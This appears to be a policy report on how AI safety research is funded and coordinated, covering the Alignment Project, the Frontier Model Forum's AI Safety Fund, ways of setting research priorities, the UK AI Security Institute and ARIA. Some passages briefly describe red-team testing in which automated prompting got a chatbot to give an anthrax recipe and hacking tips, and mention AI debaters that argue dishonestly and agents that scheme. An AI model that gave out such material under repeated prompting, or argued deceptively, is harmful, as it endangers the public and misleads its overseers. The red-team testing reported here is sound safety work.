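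Having several funders offers some protection, since most of the other backers do not sell AI models. The protection is weaker when money is short, as it apparently was before OpenAI joined. The institute may also hesitate to back research that would annoy a company from which it hopes to receive another donation or the next model. A firewall like the Health Effects Institute's would stop a sponsor from choosing projects directly, but it would not remove that reluctance.

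### The second round

When the government and the AI Security Institute announced the first awards, both said that a second round would open in the summer of 2026. In March, the institute's *Our priority research areas* still told researchers to expect this. By mid-August, its *The Alignment Project* said the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to run other academic grant programmes. The institute does not appear to have opened a new call for the Alignment Project by early December.

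The institute gave no reason with that notice. It may still offer something comparable, since the government promised it £120 million in October, more than four times the size of the first round. But its other schemes have been smaller. Its Challenge Fund offered at most £200,000 per project, less than half the Alignment Project's average award, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*.

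At least two people closely involved in the project have left the institute to found Resolution, a non-profit that studies alignment. Irving wrote that he was leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, and would stay on as an adviser to the institute. 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, introduced him in an interview as Resolution's co-founder and chief scientist. Alex Holness-Tofts, another co-founder, had led the Alignment Project's strategy and operations, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*.

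In *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the founders argued that AI companies' experimental approach neglects promising theoretical ideas, and that no large alignment organisation specialised in theory. Resolution has since received $160 million from Coefficient Giving (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). Irving did not connect the move with the second round, and the order of events alone is no reason to think the departures caused the institute to drop that round.

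### The AI Safety Fund under an outside administrator

The AI Safety Fund began with more than $10 million from the Frontier Model Forum's four founding companies and four philanthropic donors. Meridian Prime, an arm of the Meridian Institute, a US non-profit consultancy, administered the fund instead of the companies. But Meridian planned to draw on the technical expertise of the Forum's member companies, according to the Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023).

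The AI Safety Fund was much closer to a single shared fund than the Alignment Project is. Applicants dealt with one administrator, and a published template set out the grant agreement they would have to sign. The fund's *RFP* (2024), a call for research on AI and cybersecurity, stated that the fund was "independent of its funders" and that criticising them would not rule a proposal out. Applicants also had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy, plan for outside experts to check their work, and release their results openly unless this would cause harm or compromise privacy.

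The industry's fund promised researchers more on these points than the government institute did. The Alignment Project's rules contain no comparable assurance about critics of its funders, and they leave publication to case-by-case decisions.

The AI Safety Fund had a narrower scope. It supported only research on models already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Outsiders can usually study such models without special permission, which makes the projects easier to carry out. But this condition would have excluded work on a model like Anthropic's Mythos before its release, when a warning might be most useful. It also allowed little theoretical work, whereas the Alignment Project had no preference between theory and experiments.

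The fund awarded its first round of grants in April 2024 to researchers it had invited. They were to develop ways of measuring what advanced models can do and how they fail, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Inviting people is quick, but it favours researchers the administrator already knows. For the second round, the fund issued open calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content (AI-generated text, images or sound). It planned grants of $350,000 to $600,000 in biosecurity and cybersecurity, and limited cybersecurity projects to one year.

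### The administrator closes

In May 2025 the Meridian Institute (2025), the AI Safety Fund's independent administrator, announced that it was winding down. It had too little new work, and changes in US policy had made money scarce for non-profits. It would lay off most of its staff and aimed to finish by the end of September. Meridian had worked since 1997 on subjects from climate to public health, and it did not mention the fund among the causes of its trouble. Its closure apparently had nothing to do with AI or with any dispute between sponsors and researchers.

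Meridian said it would look for organisations to take over some of its projects. The Forum took over this one and has managed the money directly since then, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. It could presumably have hired another outside administrator, such as Renaissance Philanthropy, which helps to administer OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project. The Forum did not explain in its announcements why it chose to run the fund itself.

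In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 grantees, which had received more than $5 million between them. Over 100 proposals were submitted, so fewer than 11% succeeded, and the average grant was at least about $455,000. Apollo Research will build monitors to catch AI agents that scheme, meaning they secretly pursue their own goals. SecureBio will test whether AI agents can do tasks that might enable large-scale harm.

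Proposals for the cybersecurity call were due on 20 January, nearly eleven months before the Forum announced the grants. Meridian closed in between, but the Forum did not say whether the closure caused a delay, or whether Meridian or the Forum's own staff made the final choice. The December grants are therefore poor evidence of how independently the fund selects projects under its new management.

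The change still matters to researchers because some grantees will be testing models that the Forum's members sell, and the Forum, which is those members' own industry body, now controls the money. The Forum may well act scrupulously. It still describes the research as independent, but it did not repeat the earlier assurance that the fund itself is independent of its funders.

If the fund raised little more than $10 million, it had less than about $5 million left after the December grants, before subtracting the first round and administrative costs. The Forum plans to spend the remainder on narrowly defined projects that address urgent bottlenecks. As of August 2026, it had listed no news about the fund since the December announcement.

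### How the two funds compare

The dollar figure for the Alignment Project below uses the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's announcement, about $1.34 to the pound.

| | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The AI Security Institute runs the process, but each funder may score proposals and set its own grant terms | The Meridian Institute ran it until 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum has done so since |
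| Independence from AI companies | A government body is in charge, but the rules allow company funders to take part in scoring | Strong written assurances under Meridian; the companies' industry body now manages the money |
| Size | £27 million (about $36 million) for 60 projects | More than $10 million in all, with over $5 million for 11 projects in the second round |
| Durability | One round so far; the institute promised a second for summer 2026 and then called it unlikely that year | Two rounds since 2023, and a small remainder for narrow projects |

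OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project was about three quarters of the total the AI Safety Fund announced from its eight original donors. The AI industry had grown enormously in the meantime, which may be enough to explain the larger contribution. Companies may also prefer to give to a fund associated with a government, because the public is more likely to believe the results.

The AI Safety Fund initially separated sponsors from researchers better than the Alignment Project did, but this depended on one outside organisation surviving. The donors could have reduced the risk by naming a replacement in advance, or by agreeing that the Forum would hold the money only until it found one. The Alignment Project is less likely to lose its administrator, since the institute is part of a government department, but its plans for a second round lasted less than six months.

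Both funds depended on donations, with no guarantee of more to follow, unlike the research that Britain's gambling levy pays for. This affects what research they can support. A grant of a year or less is enough to test an existing model, but hardly enough to recruit a new team or train a doctoral student. The Alignment Project recommended 6 to 24 months for most projects, and only 4 to 6 months for those the institute funded directly. A team that began an 18-month project in the spring of 2026 will need new money by the autumn of 2027, and neither the institute nor the Forum has yet announced a funding round that would provide it.

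## How research priorities are set

Once funders have agreed to pay for research, their own scientists can write the agenda, a group of experts can negotiate it, a programme director can choose the questions, or a survey or scoring exercise can rank them. Many programmes mix these methods.

### An agenda written by the funder's scientists

The AI Security Institute's alignment team described its method in *UK AISI's Alignment Team: Research Agenda*. The team begins with a proposed technique for making AI systems safe and sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The first sketch has gaps. The team tries to turn each gap into a question that specialists in an established field, such as game theory, could answer without first learning all of AI safety. It then looks for those specialists and funds them.

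The team's main example is debate, in which developers train AI systems on a game that honest and accurate answers should win. A developer who relied on debate would have to defend four claims:

- The systems learned to play the game well.
- The game rewards correct answers.
- The systems will behave in use as they did in training.
- Being right most of the time is safe enough.

One known gap is that a dishonest system can quickly produce an argument too tangled for an honest opponent to refute in a practical amount of time. Finding rules that prevent this is a problem in theoretical computer science, and researchers can work on it separately from the other gaps. The team thought existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as the field had.

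With this method, the institute's staff write the research priorities and settle disagreements among themselves. Outsiders can only try to persuade them. One reader commented that debate would probably not work, but that many of the smaller problems were worth solving anyway.

A research agenda tends to neglect subjects that the people writing it do not work on. The Alignment Project acknowledged that it described some research areas in more detail than others, largely because its teams and collaborators had concentrated on them. Many of the alignment questions concerned debate and other ways for people to supervise AI on work they cannot easily check. The project told applicants not to treat detail as a sign of importance, and it welcomed proposals on other subjects. Even so, applicants can more easily write a convincing proposal for a well-described problem. The project also deliberately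 chose areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. A committee drawn from that community would find this harder to do.

### A consensus among experts

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. A planning committee of eight academics had prepared a draft, based on the International AI Safety Report and on research agendas from companies, governments and universities. Everyone at the conference could comment, and the organisers revised the text over several rounds. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents the result as points of broad agreement.

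The committee drafted the text and settled disagreements mainly by redrafting it. This favours statements that nobody strongly opposes. A project that a third of the experts think essential and the rest think useless may be worth funding, but it is unlikely to remain in the text after several rounds of comments. The organisers excluded research on AI policy and on narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

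A second meeting, in May 2026, produced an updated version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It added a fourth area, societal resilience, to the original three of risk assessment, development and control, because incidents of misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention was not enough. It also gave more weight to models that anyone can download and to AI systems that recognise when someone is testing them. The list is very long, so a funder with £20 million would still have to make most of the hard choices about what to support. The summary for policymakers covers seven areas, from child safety to loss of control, each with several priorities.

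The steering committee grew to 14 members in 2026, including Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body. Industry now helps oversee the draft as well as commenting on it. There is no sign that Meserole changed the priorities, and companies know things about their models that academics do not.

Agreement between agendas is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it partly reflects one group's opinion. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, sat on both Singapore committees and advises the Alignment Project.

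### Discretion for a programme director

Some agencies hire a specialist as a programme director for a few years and let that person build a programme. The director talks to researchers, writes a case for a particular goal and defends it to the agency's leaders, who approve the budget. The director then picks the teams and can move money from a failing project to a better one. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, one of the Alignment Project's backers, works this way.

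When a single director sets a programme's priorities and can overrule the reviewers, an idea that most experts dislike can still get funded. However, the programme may miss anything the director does not know about or believe in, and a successor may not share the director's interest in the work. In a joint programme, sponsors also have to trust one person's judgment, and they can lobby one person more easily than a large panel.

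### Surveys and rankings

Survey organisers list possible research areas, ask experts to score each one and average the scores. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists about 105 areas of AI reliability and security research. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ranked projects for reducing existential risk, including risks from AI and biology. Three of its researchers spent about 100 hours on around 300 ideas, or roughly 20 minutes per idea. They tentatively put better security at leading AI companies among the five most promising.

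Whoever writes the list of research areas has much of the power over priorities, because experts cannot vote for an area that is missing from it. Averaging the experts' scores settles disagreements without requiring anyone to compromise, but it can also hide them. An area that everyone scores 3 out of 5 gets the same average as one that half the experts score 1 and the other half score 5.

A more explicit ranking estimates how much good each pound would do:

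Score = chance of success × value if successful × share not otherwise funded ÷ cost

The third factor accounts for additionality. The figures below are invented.

| Project | Chance of success | Value if successful | Share not otherwise funded | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove that a method of supervising AI works | 10% | £200 million | 90% | £2 million | 9 |
| Build a security test for AI agents | 60% | £40 million | 50% | £1.5 million | 8 |
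| Set up a shared database of AI incidents | 90% | £20 million | 30% | £0.9 million | 6 |

The proof ranks first with a score of 9, meaning £9 of expected benefit for each £1 spent. That score assumes a 10% chance of success. If the chance is 5%, the score falls to 4.5 and the proof ranks last. It loses first place if the chance is below about 8.9%, and nobody can estimate the odds of a mathematical breakthrough that precisely.

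The other estimates are no more reliable. If all four are wrong by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, the score is wrong by a factor of about five. A ranking like this can rule out a project that scores 0.1, but it cannot reliably separate a project that scores 9 from one that scores 6.

Under joint funding, companies know more than the government about what they would pay for themselves, so a company can get public money for a project it wants by understating its own plans. For example, if companies planned to cover most of the incident database but say they will cover much less, the share that appears to lack other funding might rise from 30% to 60%. The database's score would then double to 12, moving it into first place.

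### How far experts agree

All four methods depend on people being able to tell better research from worse. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton tested this for AI safety in *TASTE*. They used an AI model to write 135 research proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to judge them. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

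Before the discussions, researchers' preferences matched one another's only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Discussion did not improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgments in which the researcher reported strong confidence, fewer than a fifth of the total.

The final test used 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had been strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. This is encouraging, but these were easy cases. The earlier figures are probably a better guide to the decisions funders find hardest, which involve proposals near the cut-off, where scores are close and few reviewers are sure.

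Some of the disagreement was avoidable. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. The schedule allowed only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a reader of the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong, an online forum, doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. But more reading time would not settle the 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations about how AI or a technique would behave, or a further 21% that came from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of progress. Researchers who agreed may also have been wrong, because nobody has carried out the projects to see which were worth doing.

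Reviewers in older fields have similar trouble. For *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Cole, Cole and Simon sent new reviewers 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already judged. The new reviews would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, whereas coin tosses would have reversed half. For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications for American medical research grants and found no agreement on their quality. All 25 had eventually won funding, though, and the reviewers might have agreed more if the sample had included weak applications.

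More reviewers would make scores more consistent. Suppose the scores of any two reviewers have a correlation of 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. By a standard statistical formula, the average score from four reviewers would then have a correlation of 0.5 with the average from another four. Reaching 0.75 would take twelve reviewers per proposal, or 9,600 reviews for the 800 applications to the Alignment Project.

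### Whether AI could choose instead

AI could supply almost any number of reviews, but it is not yet good at choosing between research proposals. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Some models changed their answers when they saw the two proposals in the opposite order. They also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question they were written for, despite instructions not to.

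Newer models do not seem to be improving on this. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that, with one shortcut removed, scores have been declining over time, especially for OpenAI's models, which have fallen below chance. He suggested that the models might have a different research philosophy from the people who judged the proposals. That is plausible, because a model that was only guessing would score around 50%, not consistently below it.

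AI does research much better when someone else has chosen the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how efficiently they chose experiments. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing power that the best human expert used to reach the same result. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. A funder could therefore reasonably use AI to improve how projects are designed, while leaving people to choose the priorities.

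### Changes at UK Research and Innovation

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) began changing how it assesses grants in October 2026. It has too many applications for its reviewers, and AI has made applications easier to write. It wants to halve processing times by 2031, with a target of 90 days for proposals on subjects that researchers choose themselves, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026).

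UKRI announced eight measures, several of which affect who sets priorities. Programme directors will have more freedom to choose an assessment method that suits their aims. UKRI will test letting its staff reject weak applications before outside experts read them. It will also concentrate its funding for government and societal priorities on larger, longer projects, which may leave less money for small teams with new ideas.

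Another trial will score proposals on several weighted criteria, to balance scientific excellence against the programme's strategic aims. Suppose one proposal scores 9 for excellence and 4 for strategic fit, and another scores 7 and 8. If excellence counts for 80% of the total, the first wins by 8.0 to 7.2. If the two criteria count equally, the second wins by 7.5 to 6.5. The reviewers' scores are the same in both cases, so the result depends on the weights the official sets.

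UKRI will also make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals. The supply of reviewers grows with the number of applications. If 800 applicants each read twelve proposals, they would produce the 9,600 reviews in the earlier example. But applicants have a reason to mark down their rivals, and a panel of applicants is unlikely to notice a subject that nobody has applied to study.

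UKRI is being cautious about using AI to assess applications. It will first compare AI's assessments of past applications with the decisions its panels made. A separate project with about £200,000 from UKRI is testing AI in four roles, including screening out poor proposals and acting as a third reviewer, according to KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*. Such trials can show whether AI imitates panels, but not whether it chooses better research. If panels are inconsistent, even an excellent AI reviewer would often disagree with them.

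The timetable may be optimistic. *Rebuilding the Assessment System* (Salter and Salandra, 2026) describes how Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that funds businesses, spent 2017 to 2026 redesigning an assessment process that had barely changed since the early 2000s.

### How sponsors shift the agenda

Sponsors' influence does not cancel out the way random disagreements between reviewers partly do when there are enough of them, because it consistently favors the same direction. It can skew what is known even when the research is sound. If companies pay for fifty careful studies of drugs for a disease and nobody pays for a study of its causes, every result may be correct, but doctors will still learn much more about the drugs than about the causes.

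*The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies on the subject. Nineteen compared research topics across funding sources and showed that companies favoured work on products and activities they could sell. Seven used internal company documents, which revealed strategies for steering whole fields towards topics that supported an industry's legal and political positions. The other ten used surveys and interviews with researchers, who were generally aware that sponsors could influence their choice of topic.

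Companies can also influence the priorities of a public research programme. Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015) studied sugar industry documents in *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda of the National Institute of Dental Research's 1971 National Caries Program*. The industry could not deny that sugar damaged teeth, so it promoted research on remedies other than eating less sugar, such as a vaccine against tooth decay and enzymes to break up plaque. The US government's call for proposals incorporated 78% of what the industry had submitted and omitted research that could have hurt sugar sales. Excluding the industry from project selection would not have corrected this, because the bias was already in the call.

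There is less evidence of this kind about AI, and AI companies, unlike sugar producers, openly discuss the dangers of their products. Their incentives still favour some questions over others. Research on making models follow instructions more reliably also makes them easier to sell, while research on whether a company should delay a profitable model has no obvious commercial sponsor. A joint programme that takes its questions mainly from industry is therefore likely to neglect the question of delay.

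## Coordination by a single national body

A government can reduce industry's influence over the research agenda by putting one public body in charge of it. That body's staff set the priorities, spend the money and negotiate with companies. The UK AI Security Institute does all of this for its own programme, although UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also fund AI safety research in Britain from separate budgets.

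### The AI Security Institute inside government

The institute is legally part of the government. Until July 2026 it was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that month, broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). He could move it without an Act of Parliament because no Act had created it.

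For the same reason, the institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model. When asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems where people use them (Clark 2025, *AI Security Institute*, written parliamentary answer).

The government's 2025 Spending Review gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. *AI oversight*, a column in Mint, put the institute's annual budget at about £66 million, so the £240 million would last a little over three and a half years. The £360 million of government backing reported in May 2026 presumably includes money from earlier years. The extra £120 million announced in October would last about 22 months at £66 million a year. But the Treasury said this money was for developing standards to guard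 against AI's risks, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*, so research may get only part of it.

The AI Security Institute's own staff do much of its research. The Star described four of them testing a chatbot in May 2026. They asked it how to make anthrax as a weapon, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. In another test, staff took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

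Repeating such tests over several years shows whether safeguards are improving. The institute's first public report on trends, published in December 2025, drew on two years of testing. The time its staff needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Staff still found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested.

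The institute also gives grants to outside researchers. These suit work such as the mathematics in the Alignment Project, which does not need the unreleased models or secret intelligence that the institute could hardly share with a university. Research that depends on such material is better done in-house. When the institute opened its Challenge Fund, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) promised to prioritise ideas that "would not be realised without this support". This criterion tests for additionality, but every applicant has an incentive to claim to meet it.

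### Its agreements with companies

Voluntary agreements let the institute test companies' models before release. Its staff look for weaknesses and tell the company what they find. The company then tries to fix the problems and reports back. Companies get expert testing, and the government gets early warning of what a model can do. The institute publishes some of its research and shares the rest only with certain government agencies and companies.

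Its relationship with Google DeepMind goes further and includes a memorandum of understanding on joint research. The government has also made its own agreements with AI companies, including a partnership with Anthropic, announced in February 2025, to explore how AI could improve public services. A different unit negotiated that partnership. The government therefore tests Anthropic's models and may also buy them. This gives ministers another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, though it is not necessarily improper, since most governments buy from companies they also inspect.

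### A new name and a narrower mission

The government announced the Anthropic partnership on the same day that it renamed the institute, which had been called the AI Safety Institute since 2023. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not study bias or freedom of speech. It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory.

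Critics thought the change was political. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* linked the new name to Britain's refusal in Paris that same week to sign an international pact on inclusive and ethical AI. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of AI, which the group considered risky. The government said the partnership was meant to assess risks.

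Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. The institute's later work mostly supports these statements. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle had listed the danger that AI could undermine human control as one of the institute's subjects. Five months later, the institute opened the Alignment Project, which deals with that danger. It also continued to study how chatbots sway people's political opinions, which has little to do with crime or weapons.

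The change still shows how exposed the institute is to ministers' decisions. A minister redefined its scope in a speech, and researchers who study bias in AI could no longer expect its support. They could apply to UKRI instead, but UKRI does not have the institute's access to unreleased models. The institute apparently cared little about the subject this minister ruled out, but another minister could as easily rule out one that it considers essential.

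### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA has more protection from ministers. Parliament created it as a separate public corporation in 2022. Ministers can give it directions only on grounds of national security, and they would need a new Act to abolish it before 2032. When Burnham broke up the science department, ARIA came under a different ministry but remained separate. Ministers still appoint its chair and set its total budget, which was initially £800 million over five years. The government then promised at least £1 billion for the four years to 2030, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025).

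The Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has £59 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's funding. A programme director decides how to spend it, and ministers do not approve individual projects. The programme aims to enable AI agents to check that critical systems are safe by using mathematical proofs. To check a power grid controller, for example, researchers first write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what must never happen, such as the voltage exceeding a certain limit. An AI system then has to prove that the controller never breaks that rule in the model. A simpler program can check the proof quickly, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. However, the proof is only as good as the model, and engineers can learn little from it about events that the model leaves out.

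ARIA's *Funded projects* shows the kinds of grants a director can make when given discretion. At least six of the theory projects have category theory in their titles, a very abstract branch of mathematics that the programme uses to build complicated models from simpler parts. Some of the project leaders are independent researchers with no university post. It is too early to judge whether investing so heavily in one mathematical approach was a good decision. ARIA lists several of the theory projects as closed, which could mean that they finished or that they failed.

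ARIA's distance from ministers did not protect it from a conflict of interest. In the summer of 2026 its chair, Matt Clifford, took a senior job at Anthropic and planned to stay on at ARIA. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister calling this a "clear conflict of interest" and asking how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford resigned from ARIA within days. Programme directors choose ARIA's projects, but the chair oversees the agency, which funds research in which Anthropic has a commercial interest. Hogarth dealt with a similar problem at the AI Security Institute by selling his Anthropic shares after he joined. The Star reported that Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, more than 200 times its value at the start of 2023.

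### Singapore's cybersecurity research programme

Singapore has coordinated cybersecurity research centrally since at least 2013, when its National Research Foundation, a department of the Prime Minister's Office, launched the National Cybersecurity R&D Programme with S$130 million for five years. The foundation later extended the programme to 2020 and raised the total to S$190 million, or about S$27 million a year. It ran the programme with security ministries and agencies, so the people who would use the research helped set its aims. It also paid for a shared laboratory at the National University of Singapore, where researchers can stage attacks and test defences without building their own equipment. The country's Cyber Security Agency has since taken a larger role, with a programme office at Nanyang Technological University.

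| | AI Security Institute | Safeguarded AI | Singapore's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Part of the Cabinet Office | Programme of ARIA, a separate public corporation | Run from the Prime Minister's Office with security agencies |
| Public money | £240 million in 2025 and a further £120 million in October 2026 | £59 million | S$190 million for 2013 to 2020 |
| Who decides what to fund | The institute's staff and selection boards | A programme director | The National Research Foundation and its partner agencies |
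| How ministers can intervene | They can move it or change its mission at any time | They appoint ARIA's chair and set its overall budget | They control the bodies that run it |

Singapore's programme is also close to ministers, and it lasted well beyond its first budget. This is weak evidence that being close to ministers is safe elsewhere, because the same party has governed Singapore since 1959, whereas the British institute has worked under three prime ministers from two parties in three years. Singapore's programme also depended less on a few companies, since researchers can build and attack an ordinary computer network without the manufacturer's permission.

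### Speed and scarce expertise

Supporters of a central body claim that it can act quickly, and the AI Security Institute's best evidence is its test of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* soon cited them, and warned that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. The institute already had the staff, the tests and an agreement with Anthropic, all of which a university would have needed months to arrange.

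The institute has been less consistent in awarding grants. It planned to announce the winners of its Challenge Fund within 12 weeks of opening it, but the Alignment Project took more than six months after opening to make its first awards. The institute has also been slow at times to respond to Parliament. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that it took almost two months to confirm a meeting with his committee and then proposed a date when MPs would be away. The same small staff has to test models, run grants, advise ministers and talk to MPs, so an urgent task in one area can delay the others.

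Having scarce experts in one place helps when a question crosses several fields. For example, working out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes biologists, security officials and people who know how to attack AI models. At the institute, they can discuss secret results in the same building. Few universities could assemble such a team, and if several public bodies tried, they would mostly compete for the same people. But concentrating the experts also means that a handful of resignations can weaken the whole national effort.

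### Changes of staff and ministers

The institute has lost several leaders from full-time posts. Oliver Ilott, its founding director, left for a more senior government job in 2025. Adam Beaumont, formerly of GCHQ, replaced him as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By September 2026 the director was Henry de Zoete, the third in about a year. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, has also left. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had split her time between the institute and the prime minister's office since August 2025, and stepped back from both jobs at the end of September 2026.

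None of them is known to have left over a dispute. Leung cited personal circumstances and stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Hogarth has been involved since the beginning, which gives the institute some continuity. The turnover has not visibly slowed the institute's testing, but effects on multi-year research would be harder to see.

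Ministers have changed just as often. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025 and lost her post when Burnham took office ten months later. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise departments at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The government replied that moving AI policy to the centre reflected its urgency. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now attends Cabinet, so the upheaval may have increased the institute's influence, even though it threatened to unsettle its staff.

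That influence brings more work. On 30 November 2026 Burnham announced that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and offered its expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. In less than two years, ministers have asked it first to concentrate on security and crime, and then to help write international rules. These tasks overlap, but standards and diplomacy take senior scientists' time away from research.

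The government is also spreading the work among more bodies. Reid noted that its strategy was to form new institutions outside existing departments, including the AI Biosecurity Lab and an AI Economics Institute. These should take over some of the AI Security Institute's subjects, but somebody will have to coordinate all of these bodies, most likely an AI taskforce in the prime minister's office.

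### One partner for AI companies

A single body also saves companies time. Suppose five companies and eight research groups need agreements on access to models. If every group negotiates with every company, they need 40 agreements. If a central body negotiates for all of them, it needs five with the companies and eight with the groups, or 13. This saves time only if the companies let the central body share its access with the groups.

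A central agreement carries the risk that every group loses access at once. Suppose each agreement with a particular company has a 20% chance of ending in any year, independently of the others. If eight groups have separate agreements, one or two would typically lose access to that company's models in a year. If they share a central agreement, there is an 80% chance that no group loses access and a 20% chance that all eight do.

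The institute came close to this in September 2026. In June, a minister had told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a few organisations to get Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Then Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*). Later that month, it emerged that the Trump administration had asked both companies not to give the institute new models until American officials had reviewed them (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

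Having several British testing bodies would probably not have helped, because the American request would have applied to them too. In October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. He admitted that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" could not assume that any arrangement was permanent, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

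There is no public evidence that the institute has softened its findings to keep companies' goodwill. In a letter to Burnham in November, it warned that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and might not be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AI companies are unlikely to have welcomed that warning. But the institute published the letter at Burnham's request and keeps much of its other work private, so outsiders cannot check whether it is equally blunt about particular companies.

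A legal right to test models would make the institute less dependent on companies' goodwill. Britain could make access a condition of selling AI models in the country, so companies that refused would lose their British customers. But an American company might accept that loss if its own government told it not to share a model.

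## Coordination through networks

When the money for a field belongs to several ministries, companies or countries, often nobody has the power to create a central body, and the funders can only coordinate by agreement. *Mapping the cybersecurity institutional landscape* (Kuerbis and Badiei, 2017) contrasts this kind of network with markets, where prices and contracts determine who does what, and hierarchies, where an authority can compel people to act. The members of a network negotiate, and each can choose whether to cooperate. This freedom makes a network easy to join, but it also means that nobody can make a member pay for research it does not want.

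### Three ways to run a network

*Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008) defines a network as three or more legally independent organisations that pursue a common goal as well as their own. It describes three ways to run one. Under shared governance, the members make decisions together and have no separate office. Under a lead organisation, one member makes the main decisions and handles the administration, as a hospital may do for the clinics around it. In the third form, a separate administrative organisation exists only to run the network. It may be a single coordinator or an office with a director, staff and a board of members.

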